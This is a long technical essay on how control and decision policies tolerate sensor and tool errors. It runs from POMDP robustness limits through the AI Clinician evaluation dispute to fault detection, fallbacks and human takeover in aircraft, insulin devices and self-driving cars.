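For Tiger with an acceptable loss of 5%, the first eight midpoints, from 0.5 down to 0.0039, fail. The ninth, 0.00195, passes, and the search then converges to about 0.0031. The search takes 24 rounds to reach the precision that Kraske and colleagues used, one ten-millionth.

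Each round finds the worst observation model for one value of δ. The program tracks each combination of a true state and a memory state of the policy. It alternates between two half-steps. In the first, the world changes, and in the second, a reading arrives and the memory changes. During the second half-step, the program moves as much probability as δ allows towards the readings that lead to the worst results. Keeping the half-steps separate ensures that the altered probabilities of the readings still add up to 1.

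### Errors that stay fixed and errors that change

As in robust planning, the amount of sensor error a policy can tolerate depends on whether the error may change during operation. In the *sticky* version, the altered probabilities depend only on the state and the action. In the *non-sticky* version, they may also depend on the full history. Kraske and colleagues proved that the policy's current memory state can replace the full history, which makes the problem much smaller.

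They illustrate the difference with a rover that can cross sand if the grains are large and smooth, or small and angular. The rover measures the grain size and then the texture. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover should go around. If it has measured the size correctly, a wrong texture reading sends it into the sand. If it has measured the size incorrectly, a correct texture reading does. A non-sticky error can therefore do the most damage by making the texture sensor less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second, whereas a sticky error has to be the same in both.

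The difference in this example is small. For an acceptable loss of 10%, the policy tolerates a δ of 0.108 if the error is sticky and 0.101 if it isn't. The non-sticky limit never exceeds the sticky one, so an engineer can safely use it for both versions. It is also easier to compute. On a problem with 6,273 states, the non-sticky program took about six minutes and the sticky one took almost three and a half hours. The sticky program also ran out of memory on a version of Tiger with only 14 states.

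### Why Tiger tolerates so little

Kraske and colleagues applied the non-sticky test to near-optimal policies for Tiger and RockSample. In RockSample, a standard problem, a robot crosses a grid, uses an imperfect sensor to judge which rocks are worth collecting, and earns a reward for collecting good rocks and for reaching the exit. The table gives the largest δ for each acceptable loss.

| Acceptable loss of value | Tiger | RockSample, 5 by 5 grid |
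|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 |

The sensor error that causes a 5% loss is about 45 times as large in RockSample as in Tiger, mainly because the profit in Tiger is a small difference between large amounts. With 85% accurate hearing, a game of Tiger brings in an average of 9.7 from prizes and loses 3.0 to the tiger and 2.7 to listening, which leaves 4.0. A 5% loss is only 0.2 per game, and one extra meeting with the tiger in 550 games is enough to cause it. In RockSample, a wrong reading may waste a rock, but the robot can still reach the exit. Whatever probabilities the readings had, the policy would lose at most 35% of its value.

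Expressing the limit as a percentage exaggerates the contrast. If a policy's gains and losses nearly cancel, 5% of its value is a tiny amount, so the test will make the policy look fragile. An operator who knows what a failure costs should set the acceptable loss in those units instead.

The limit becomes useful when the engineer compares it with the accuracy of the calibration. After 100 labelled growls, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, and if the player's true accuracy is that much lower than measured, the Tiger policy loses nearly two thirds of its value. Reducing two standard errors to a limit of 0.0031 would take about 53,000 labelled growls, whereas a limit of 0.14 would take 26 with a sensor of similar accuracy. For Tiger, it would be more sensible to change the policy, for example by waiting for a lead of three growls, than to collect that much data.

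### Two inspection policies with the same error rate

A factory example from Kraske and colleagues shows that two policies can perform equally well under their nominal models but tolerate very different errors. Half the parts are bad. One policy uses an instrument that is right 99% of the time, and the other uses one that is right 90.2% of the time. Both let through about 1 bad part in 100.

The less accurate instrument can reach that rate only if the policy measures some parts more than once. A simple version of such a policy accepts a part only after two passing readings. A bad part then gets through with probability 0.098 × 0.098, or slightly under 1%. With the better instrument, one passing reading is enough.

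Now suppose the factory can accept 5 bad parts in 100. The single reading reaches that limit when the instrument's accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, from 99% to 95%. The double reading reaches it when accuracy falls by 12.6 points, from 90.2% to 77.6%. Kraske and colleagues' calculation gives the same ranking for their two policies, until the limit is so high that every bad part may pass.

The cheaper instrument is not necessarily better. The score counts only bad parts that get through, so a policy that rejects every part would score perfectly however large the sensor error. The two-reading rule rejects 19% of good parts, compared with 1% for the single reading. Its advantage also depends on the two readings having independent errors. If a badly aligned gauge repeats its mistakes, like the echo in Tiger, nearly 10% of bad parts get through. The instrument's overall accuracy would still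 be 90.2%, so checking that figure would not reveal the problem.

### Injecting noise and offsets separately

The calculation requires a list of possible readings and a policy with a fixed number of memory states. For a neural network that receives camera estimates, engineers usually add errors to its inputs in simulation. They should test random noise and constant offsets separately, because a policy may handle one well and the other badly.

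In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much sensor error a policy could bear when controlling a robot hand that fits a cap on a bottle, a plunger into a syringe or a cap on a marker pen without a second hand or clamp. The policy is a recurrent network that receives the hand's 22 joint angles and a camera-based estimate of where the two parts are. During training, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to each position coordinate. They then tested noise of up to 3 centimetres. In a separate test, they kept the 1-centimetre noise and added an offset of up to 3 centimetres that stayed constant throughout each attempt.

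On the marker task, the policy scored 1,280 under training conditions, 964 with 3 centimetres of noise and 671 with a 3-centimetre offset. The typical error was about the same size in both tests, but the offset lowered the score almost twice as much. On the bottle and syringe tasks, performance stayed above 60% with 3 centimetres of noise.

Averaging reduces only the noise. At 15 readings per second, a policy with memory could average 3 centimetres of independent noise down to about 0.8 centimetres within one second if the part kept still. Pei and colleagues suggest that memory of the joint angles may explain the policy's robustness, since the hand's own movements partly indicate where the parts are.

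For comparison, a policy that receives only the joint angles scored 338 on the marker task, so even a badly offset camera was better than no camera. On the syringe task, larger offsets made the full policy perform worse than the joint-angle policy. An engineer who finds the offset at which this happens knows how accurate the camera must be to help the robot at all.

Neither test reproduces what happens when a finger covers one of the parts. To measure the errors this causes, Pei and colleagues kept each object still and varied how much of it the camera could see. Most of the valid position estimates were within 1.5 centimetres, but when much of the object was hidden, the tracker sometimes made large errors or lost the object. On the real robot, these errors would come in clusters and depend on what the fingers were doing. If the tracker loses a part, the robot's software can repeat the last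 accepted position for up to 120 camera frames, or four seconds, and nothing in the policy's inputs indicates that the position is old. A fuller test would therefore freeze the simulated readings for several seconds when the fingers are most likely to block the view.

The policy also completed the assembly on the real hand, in 15 of 20 attempts with the bottle, 17 with the syringe and 16 with the marker. This shows that the method can work outside the simulator, but 20 attempts per object are too few to measure reliability precisely. For the marker, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 runs still has a 5% chance of showing no failures.

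### Plausible errors from software tools

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task by calling tools such as a database or a booking system. The tool's output corresponds to a sensor reading. A failed call usually produces an error message, but a tool can also return a wrong answer in the right format.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs with an error message and in 59% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of runs where the call had worked correctly, so the 59% overstates how well they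 recognised wrong values. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

The study also shows why a fault test needs repeated runs without faults. Two normal runs of the same model on the same task left the environment in the same final state only 63% of the time. Runs given a wrong value matched a normal run's final state 60% of the time. Without the comparison, an engineer might blame the fault for all of the 40% that didn't match, though most of that is ordinary variation. Comparing final states also misses some of the harm, because an agent can leave the environment in the right state and still give the user a wrong number.

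Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, looked at final answers instead. They altered what a data-analysis tool returned but left the source tables intact, so the agent could still find the right answer. For example, the tool might return the correct highest revenue but attach it to the wrong shop. On 118 tasks, the success rates of three agent programs running a GPT model fell from 92–99% to 59–67%.

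When Tao and Yin corrupted only the first relevant result, having the agent redo the task helped, even without an instruction to check anything. When later results could be corrupted too, some agents checked the answer and still adopted the wrong one. As with the factory's gauge, a second measurement helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's error. Both studies used small or older models, so their percentages may not hold for the strongest current ones, but their test designs would work for newer models.

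### What past records leave out

A hospital can't inject errors into the treatment of real patients, and no simulator reproduces patients well enough to replace real ones. Researchers therefore often use records of what doctors did and how the patients fared to estimate how well a new policy would do. A common method, *importance sampling*, weights each patient's record by the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded treatments, divided by the probability that the doctors would. Records of treatments the new policy would not have chosen get little or no weight.

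The method needs the doctors' probabilities given everything that influenced both their decision and the outcome. Doctors see things that never reach the database, such as a patient's colour or how quickly someone is getting worse. Suppose that two kinds of patient look identical in the records, but a doctor at the bedside can usually tell them apart:

| Patients | Share | Doctors give the drug to | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
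|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50% | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Deteriorating | 50% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

The drug helps deteriorating patients and makes no difference to the others. Under the doctors' care, 81.5% of all patients survive. If nobody received the drug, 72.5% would survive.

The records suggest the opposite. Of the patients who received no drug, 90% were stable, so 90.5% of them survived. Of those who received it, 90% were deteriorating, and 72.5% survived. The records don't distinguish stable patients from deteriorating ones, so importance sampling gives every untreated patient the same weight and estimates that 90.5% of patients would survive if the drug were never used. That estimate is 18 percentage points too high, and more records of the same kind would make it more precise without correcting the error. It also ranks never using the drug above the doctors' policy, even though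 more patients would die.

If the database recorded which patients were deteriorating, the same method would give the right answer. Untreated deteriorating patients are rare, so each would count nine times as much as an untreated stable patient, and the estimate would fall to 72.5%.

An engineer might check the records by using them to predict the doctors' own results. Half of the patients received the drug, so the prediction is the average of 72.5% and 90.5%, or 81.5%, which exactly matches the true figure. The check can't reveal the error because it tests only the decisions doctors actually made, with whatever they knew at the time.

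Kraske and colleagues' reversed question is useful here too. The engineer can ask how strongly information missing from the records would have to affect doctors' decisions to change the conclusion, rather than whether doctors had such information. Suppose that doctors treat a share t of deteriorating patients and 1 − t of stable ones. At t = 0.5, the hidden information has no effect on treatment and the records correctly favour the drug. Once t exceeds 0.64, they favour withholding it, and doctors could pass that threshold by being only moderately good at recognising the sicker patients.

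### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for dosing intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the policy's training data came from 17,083 intensive-care patients, with each stay divided into four-hour blocks. A program sorted the patients' vital signs, laboratory results and other data into 750 groups and treated each group as a fully known state. Komorowski and colleagues then solved the resulting MDP for the doses that maximised expected 90-day survival, and estimated the policy's results from the records of patients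 whom doctors had treated.

Lower mortality among patients whose doctors followed a system's recommendations does not by itself show that the recommendations help. In the example above, patients whose doctors followed the advice never to use the drug survived more often than the rest because they were less ill to begin with. Some readers still took the estimates as evidence of benefit. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reported that mortality was significantly lower when doctors' doses matched the recommendations, and concluded that such systems could far exceed the experience of human clinicians.

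Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their own version of the model and scored a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. In most of their repeated evaluations, this policy scored higher than the doctors. Withholding both treatments from all patients with sepsis would be dangerous, so the result casts doubt on the evaluation method.

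Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the no-drug score was misleading. It counts only patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. Komorowski and colleagues denied that their own policy benefited in the same way, arguing that it recommends more vasopressors on average than the doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

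These are fair objections to treating the critique as a replication. The point about vasopressors also shows that the AI Clinician hadn't simply learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the policy's score was right. Hidden differences between patients can distort the comparison of any two doses within a group, whichever is larger. The method had ranked a dangerous policy above the doctors, so its score for a less obviously bad policy needed support from other evidence.

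The reply included a check of the model, but this kind of check can't detect the problem. Simulated patients who received the doctors' usual treatment had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. Komorowski and colleagues had also excluded treatments that doctors rarely chose. This is a sensible precaution against doses with little evidence, but it doesn't explain why doctors chose a common dose for one patient and not for another.

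One of the disputed cases shows how much a record can omit. Jeter and colleagues presented a patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours while the doctors hardly increased the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues replied that external factors most probably explained this, and that the patient perhaps should not have been in the data. They may well be right, since the patient might, for example, have been receiving only limited care. But a policy trained on the recorded measurements can't take such a reason into account.

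Long records cause a separate problem, even without hidden variables, because the estimate can depend on very few patients. The average patient had about 14 four-hour steps. If a policy with one fixed choice per state agreed with the doctors half the time at each step, it would match the complete treatment of only about 1 patient in 16,000. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that evaluating a policy from records is very difficult. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and called for tests on new patients before any clinical use.

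Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compared its learned policy with the doctors' decisions, random treatment and no treatment. The last two are useful controls because an evaluation method that ranks either of them highly is probably unreliable. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data to study how doctors respond to its advice. Their responses matter for a system that only makes suggestions, but they don't show whether the suggested doses help patients.

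The AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London also planned tests in working hospitals. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study in which intensive-care doctors would evaluate the system running in real time at two sites, with 64 participants. Another registry's entry for *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) gives a start date of February 2023 and a planned end date of June 2023, but lists the study's status as unknown and has not been updated since the study began. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists a separate observational study, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, as still enrolling.

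Running a policy passively, while doctors still choose treatments, can show whether live readings reach it correctly and how often doctors would reject its advice. Researchers can also ask doctors for their reasons, which could identify variables missing from the records. But a passive run can't show how patients would fare on the recommended doses, because they don't receive them. That requires a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the policy's advice, so that hidden differences between patients balance out on average. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, still lists the lack of studies demonstrating outcomes in new patients as one of the main limitations of AI models in the field.

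## Running the policy: fault detection, fallback and human takeover

A thermometer can start to drift after the policy that uses it has passed every test. A running system therefore has to keep checking its readings and have a safe action to take when they fail the check.

### Comparing readings with predictions

A filter predicts each reading before it arrives. The *residual* is the actual reading minus that prediction, and the model determines how large residuals should normally be. In the tank of liquid, the filter always predicts a reading of zero, so the residual is the reading itself. Its variance is 3.81 from the tank plus 4 from the thermometer, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees.

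A simple alarm goes off when a residual is more than three standard deviations from zero, or 8.4 degrees here. If the thermometer suddenly starts reading 10 degrees too high, the first faulty reading has a 72% chance of triggering the alarm. But a healthy thermometer also triggers it about once in 370 readings, or every six minutes if the controller takes one reading per second. Raising the limit to five standard deviations reduces false alarms to about one every 20 days, but the alarm then catches the first faulty reading only 8% of the time.

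A small constant offset is much harder to detect. When the thermometer reads 1 degree too high, the tank settles 1.52 degrees below its target, but the readings average only 0.52 below. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 ÷ √n, so 0.52 reaches an alarm limit of three standard deviations when n is about 260. Even then, the alarm has only a 50% chance of going off, because random error is equally likely to put the average on either side of the limit. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 530 readings. The alarm also can't distinguish the offset from a steady heat loss.

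A second thermometer with equal noise and no bias makes the offset easier to detect. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the tank's temperature and leaves a difference with a mean of 1 degree and a variance of 8. The average difference reaches three standard deviations after 72 pairs of readings, and about 147 pairs give a 90% chance of detection. Heat loss doesn't affect this test, because it changes both readings equally.

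Unusually small residuals can also indicate a fault. If the thermometer sticks at zero, every residual is zero and the controller makes no corrections, so after ten steps the tank is typically about 15 degrees from its target. An alarm triggered only by large residuals would never go off. With a working thermometer, three readings in a row within half a degree of zero are about as rare as one reading beyond three standard deviations, so an alarm triggered by too little variation would detect this fault within a few steps.

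### Glucose sensors that read too low

In November 2025, the medical-device company Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar, could give falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line and estimated that the line had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States, half of which had already been used or had expired. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide by 7 January 2026. The reports associate these injuries and deaths with the fault but don't establish that it caused each one.

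The FDA warns that a person who trusts a falsely low reading may eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay insulin. Either response raises blood sugar that may already be too high. An automatic pump following the same readings would make a similar mistake by giving less insulin. Its log could still look normal, as with the automatic oxygen supply.

Abbott told users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations. This amounts to a residual test in which the wearer makes the prediction. It can catch a large error, but someone who feels well and expects a low reading has no reason to check when one appears. These sensors are also meant to replace blood tests in treatment decisions, so normal use doesn't include regular comparison with a meter.

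A few comparisons with the meter could be enough to detect a large offset. Suppose a sensor reads 40 milligrams per decilitre too low, and both the sensor and the meter have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 15. After three comparisons, the expected average difference is more than three times its standard deviation. A second sensor from the same production line would be a much poorer check, because it might have the same fault.

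### Redundancy and shared faults

If two sensors disagree, a controller can detect that one is wrong but not which one. With three, it can use the middle reading. If three thermometers read 20, 21 and 85 degrees, the average is 42 but the middle reading is 21, so one faulty sensor does little harm. This is a simple form of *voting*, and it fails if two sensors are wrong in the same direction.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An automatic function called MCAS could push the nose down based on only one of them on each flight. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the left sensor read 21 degrees higher than the right. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had probably misaligned the left sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20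 times before the crash, which killed all 189 people on board. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019, after the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right sensor read about 15.

Detecting either fault would not have required averaging readings over a long period. In the redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, the software compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two sensors are enough because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A function that must keep running needs a third sensor, or some other evidence of which reading is right.

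Extra sensors add weight and expense, so designers have to choose which sensors to back up. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that makes this choice for an already trained policy. It measures the policy's reward with one or two sensors missing, then searches for the best set of backups within a budget. The sensors have to be considered together because the benefit of one backup can depend on the others. If a task needs two sensors and each fails independently in 20% of runs, the task succeeds in 64% of runs. A backup for one sensor raises this to 77%, and backups for both raise it to 92%, so the second backup adds more than the first.

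The calculation follows Nüßlein and colleagues in squaring the probability of losing a reading when there is a backup, which lowers it from 20% to 4% here. This is correct only if the main sensor and its backup fail independently. If each fails in 1% of runs, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together in 0.11% of runs, about eleven times the 0.01% that squaring gives. The method also treats a failed sensor as providing no data, so it doesn't cover a sensor that keeps giving plausible wrong readings.

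Redundant sensors failed from a shared cause on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009. The aircraft had three airspeed probes, and ice crystals had probably blocked them, according to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator. The flight computers correctly detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent and disconnected the autopilot, but they had no reliable airspeed left to use.

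A different kind of instrument is less likely to share the fault. An aircraft's pitch and engine thrust provide a rough check on its airspeed, and neither measurement depends on the probes. In the tank, the heater's power use could provide a similar check if the engineer knows how much heat the tank normally loses.

### Margins that grow with the estimation error

A controller can act more cautiously before a sensor failure is confirmed. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and changes only those that might lead to an unsafe state. It is separate from the filter that estimates the state, but it can use that filter's estimate and error to set its safety margin.

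Suppose the product in the tank spoils at 10 degrees above the target. The safety filter requires the temperature that the controller aims for to be at least three standard deviations below this limit, so the chance of reaching it in the next step is at most 0.13%. When readings go missing, the estimate becomes less accurate and the margin has to grow:

| Readings missing in a row | Standard deviation of the next temperature | Highest allowed aim, relative to the target |
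|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | +4.1 |
| 1 | 2.55 | +2.4 |
| 2 | 3.22 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 3.99 | −2.0 |

Under the ordinary rule, the controller aims for the target itself, so the safety filter changes nothing until the third missing reading. The filter then lowers that aim by 2 degrees.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of the safety filter for robots that estimate their state from camera images. A *control barrier function* assigns each state a number that is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. The usual filter limits how fast this number may fall, with a stricter limit near the edge. The paper adds a margin that grows with the largest possible estimation error, so that the action is safe for every state within that error of the estimate.

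For a car, a wider margin usually means a lower speed. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from a speed of 20 metres per second. If an obstacle measured at 40 metres could be 15 metres closer, the highest safe speed falls to 15.8 metres per second, and any delay in braking lowers it further.

Such a guarantee holds only if the error stays within the assumed limit. If fog or glare makes the camera much less accurate and the software keeps using the limit for clear weather, the safety margin will be too small. Even a correct limit can be so large that no action is guaranteed to be safe. Suppose the centre of a robot must stay within a strip 1.4 metres wide to avoid the walls of a corridor. If its position estimate can be off by more than 0.7 metres in either direction, no estimated position guarantees that it is clear of both walls, so the designer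 needs to provide a fallback.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many machines can stop when they lose a sensor, but stopping an insulin pump can cause harm. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of an agency notice from November 2026, describes Tandem Mobi pumps that wrongly detected blockages and suspended insulin delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By 28 October 2026, the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

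Suspending delivery does little additional harm if the tube is blocked, because little or no insulin is reaching the patient, but after a false alarm the suspension itself cuts off the insulin. The balance depends on how common the two cases are. If real blockages occur once in 1,000 hours and false alarms once in 100, ten out of eleven suspensions interrupt a pump that was working. Repeating the check before suspending could prevent some of these interruptions, but it would delay the response to a real blockage. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, an earlier notice about false motor failures in the same pump, tells users who get that alert to switch to a backup method of taking insulin. This keeps the treatment going if the user notices the alert and has the backup within reach.

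Moving to a safer place can also be the wrong response. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic, as it was programmed to do. The car dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. These details come from Cruise's recall notice and a report published in January 2024 by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate. The investigation found that one camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software failed to track them.

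After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible because a stopped car blocks traffic and may be hit. But the software chose to pull over based on a single classification of the crash. The decision has the same structure as opening a door in Tiger. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as harmful as staying in the lane. Pulling over is then better only if the probability that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. When a pedestrian has just disappeared in front of the car, no classifier output could justify that much confidence. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay in place after a crash of this kind.

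Staying in a traffic lane can also be dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, relays reports by the news site Electrek about two Teslas that stopped on US freeways in October 2025. Other vehicles hit both cars, killing their drivers. Tesla confirmed in filings that driver assistance was engaged, but redacted its account of what happened. The public doesn't know why the cars stopped, so the crashes can't be counted as fallback failures.

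The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that regulators and engineers should set a minimum standard for how a car stops. SAE J3016, the main standard for classifying driving automation, uses *minimal risk condition* for the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith objects in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* to counting a pause in an active lane, where a human driver would not stop, as a minimal risk condition. A car that pauses there to wait for remote help arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car handles its own fallback.

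A car often has several possible fallbacks: slowing down and leaving a larger gap, taking the next exit, pulling onto the shoulder, or stopping in its lane. The ones that disturb traffic least tend to require the most information, since a car has to know what is beside it before it can pull over. The designer therefore has to decide which sensors each fallback needs, and choose one that can run without the failed ones. Pilots who lose their airspeed readings, for example, set a pitch and an engine thrust that are known to keep the aircraft at a safe speed. Fixed settings wouldn't work for long in the tank, where uncorrected deviations keep growing.

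### What the person can see

A common fallback is to hand control to a person. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control just as their airspeed readings became unreliable. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

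The BEA found that neither pilot at the controls had been trained to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning also became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning even though the aircraft was still stalled. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed rose and the warning started again, so a rule meant to exclude bad readings made the right action seem to cause the stall.

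Boeing had relied on pilots to recover from a faulty activation of MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of such an activation had reproduced the aircraft's trim movement, but not the alerts that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also set off. The pilots on the two accident flights had to deal with both. A test of human takeover should therefore start with the sensor fault and show the person all its effects.

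### How much time is left

A human can't take over in time if the system detects a fault too late. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. FSD relies only on cameras, so Tesla added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

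Glare can make an occupied road look empty, just as the office robot's sensor reads "no mail" when it is too far from the mailbox to detect any. If FSD has been tracking a car and suddenly stops detecting it, the missing detection produces a large residual. If FSD never detected the car, it has no prediction to compare against, so it has to recognise the poor visibility from the image itself.

Tesla's analysis found that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA couldn't establish when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The nine crashes also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because limits in Tesla's data may have caused others to go unreported. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It has not yet ruled on whether the cars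 have a defect.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA says the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off.

These delays reduce the time available for braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary vehicle. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 109 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. If the driver needs 3 seconds to look up and understand the situation, the alert must come at least 5.1 seconds before. With one second's warning, even a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds would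 hit the vehicle before touching the brake.

### When every car asks at once

Remote supervision is also limited because one event can trigger help requests from many machines at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

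SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, and one stalled taxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, uses Waymo's data to report nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, though one car may account for several. The hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a city official who said dispatchers had to call it 31 times, and reports one wait of 53 minutes.

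Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car, but a hypothetical fleet shows how quickly remote assistance can fail. Suppose 1,000 cars share 15 remote workers, each request takes one minute to answer, and a car stays stopped until a worker has answered its request. The table gives the average number of cars stopped at any moment.

| Driving time between requests | Remote workers | Cars stopped |
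|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 15 | about 8 |
| 20 minutes | 15 | 700 |
| 20 minutes | 30 | 400 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | about 14 |

In the second row, 15 workers can release only 15 cars a minute. Each car then drives for 20 minutes, so only 300 are moving at a time, and the other 700 wait an average of 47 minutes per stop. Doubling the staff still leaves 400 cars stopped. Making the cars request help a quarter as often almost eliminates the queue. A company that set its staffing from ordinary days, when each car goes two hours between requests, would see no sign of this problem because almost half of its workers would be idle.

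The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith points out that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so releasing certain cars first could have freed several more. A queue that treats every request separately would not prioritize those cars. He also notes that a power cut can disable the mobile network, in which case no number of remote workers would help.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet. Wang reports that the company can now tell all its cars about a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark intersections without requesting confirmation. This removes many of the requests, but it also replaces thousands of separate human checks with a single message, and an error in that message would give every car that receives it the same false information.
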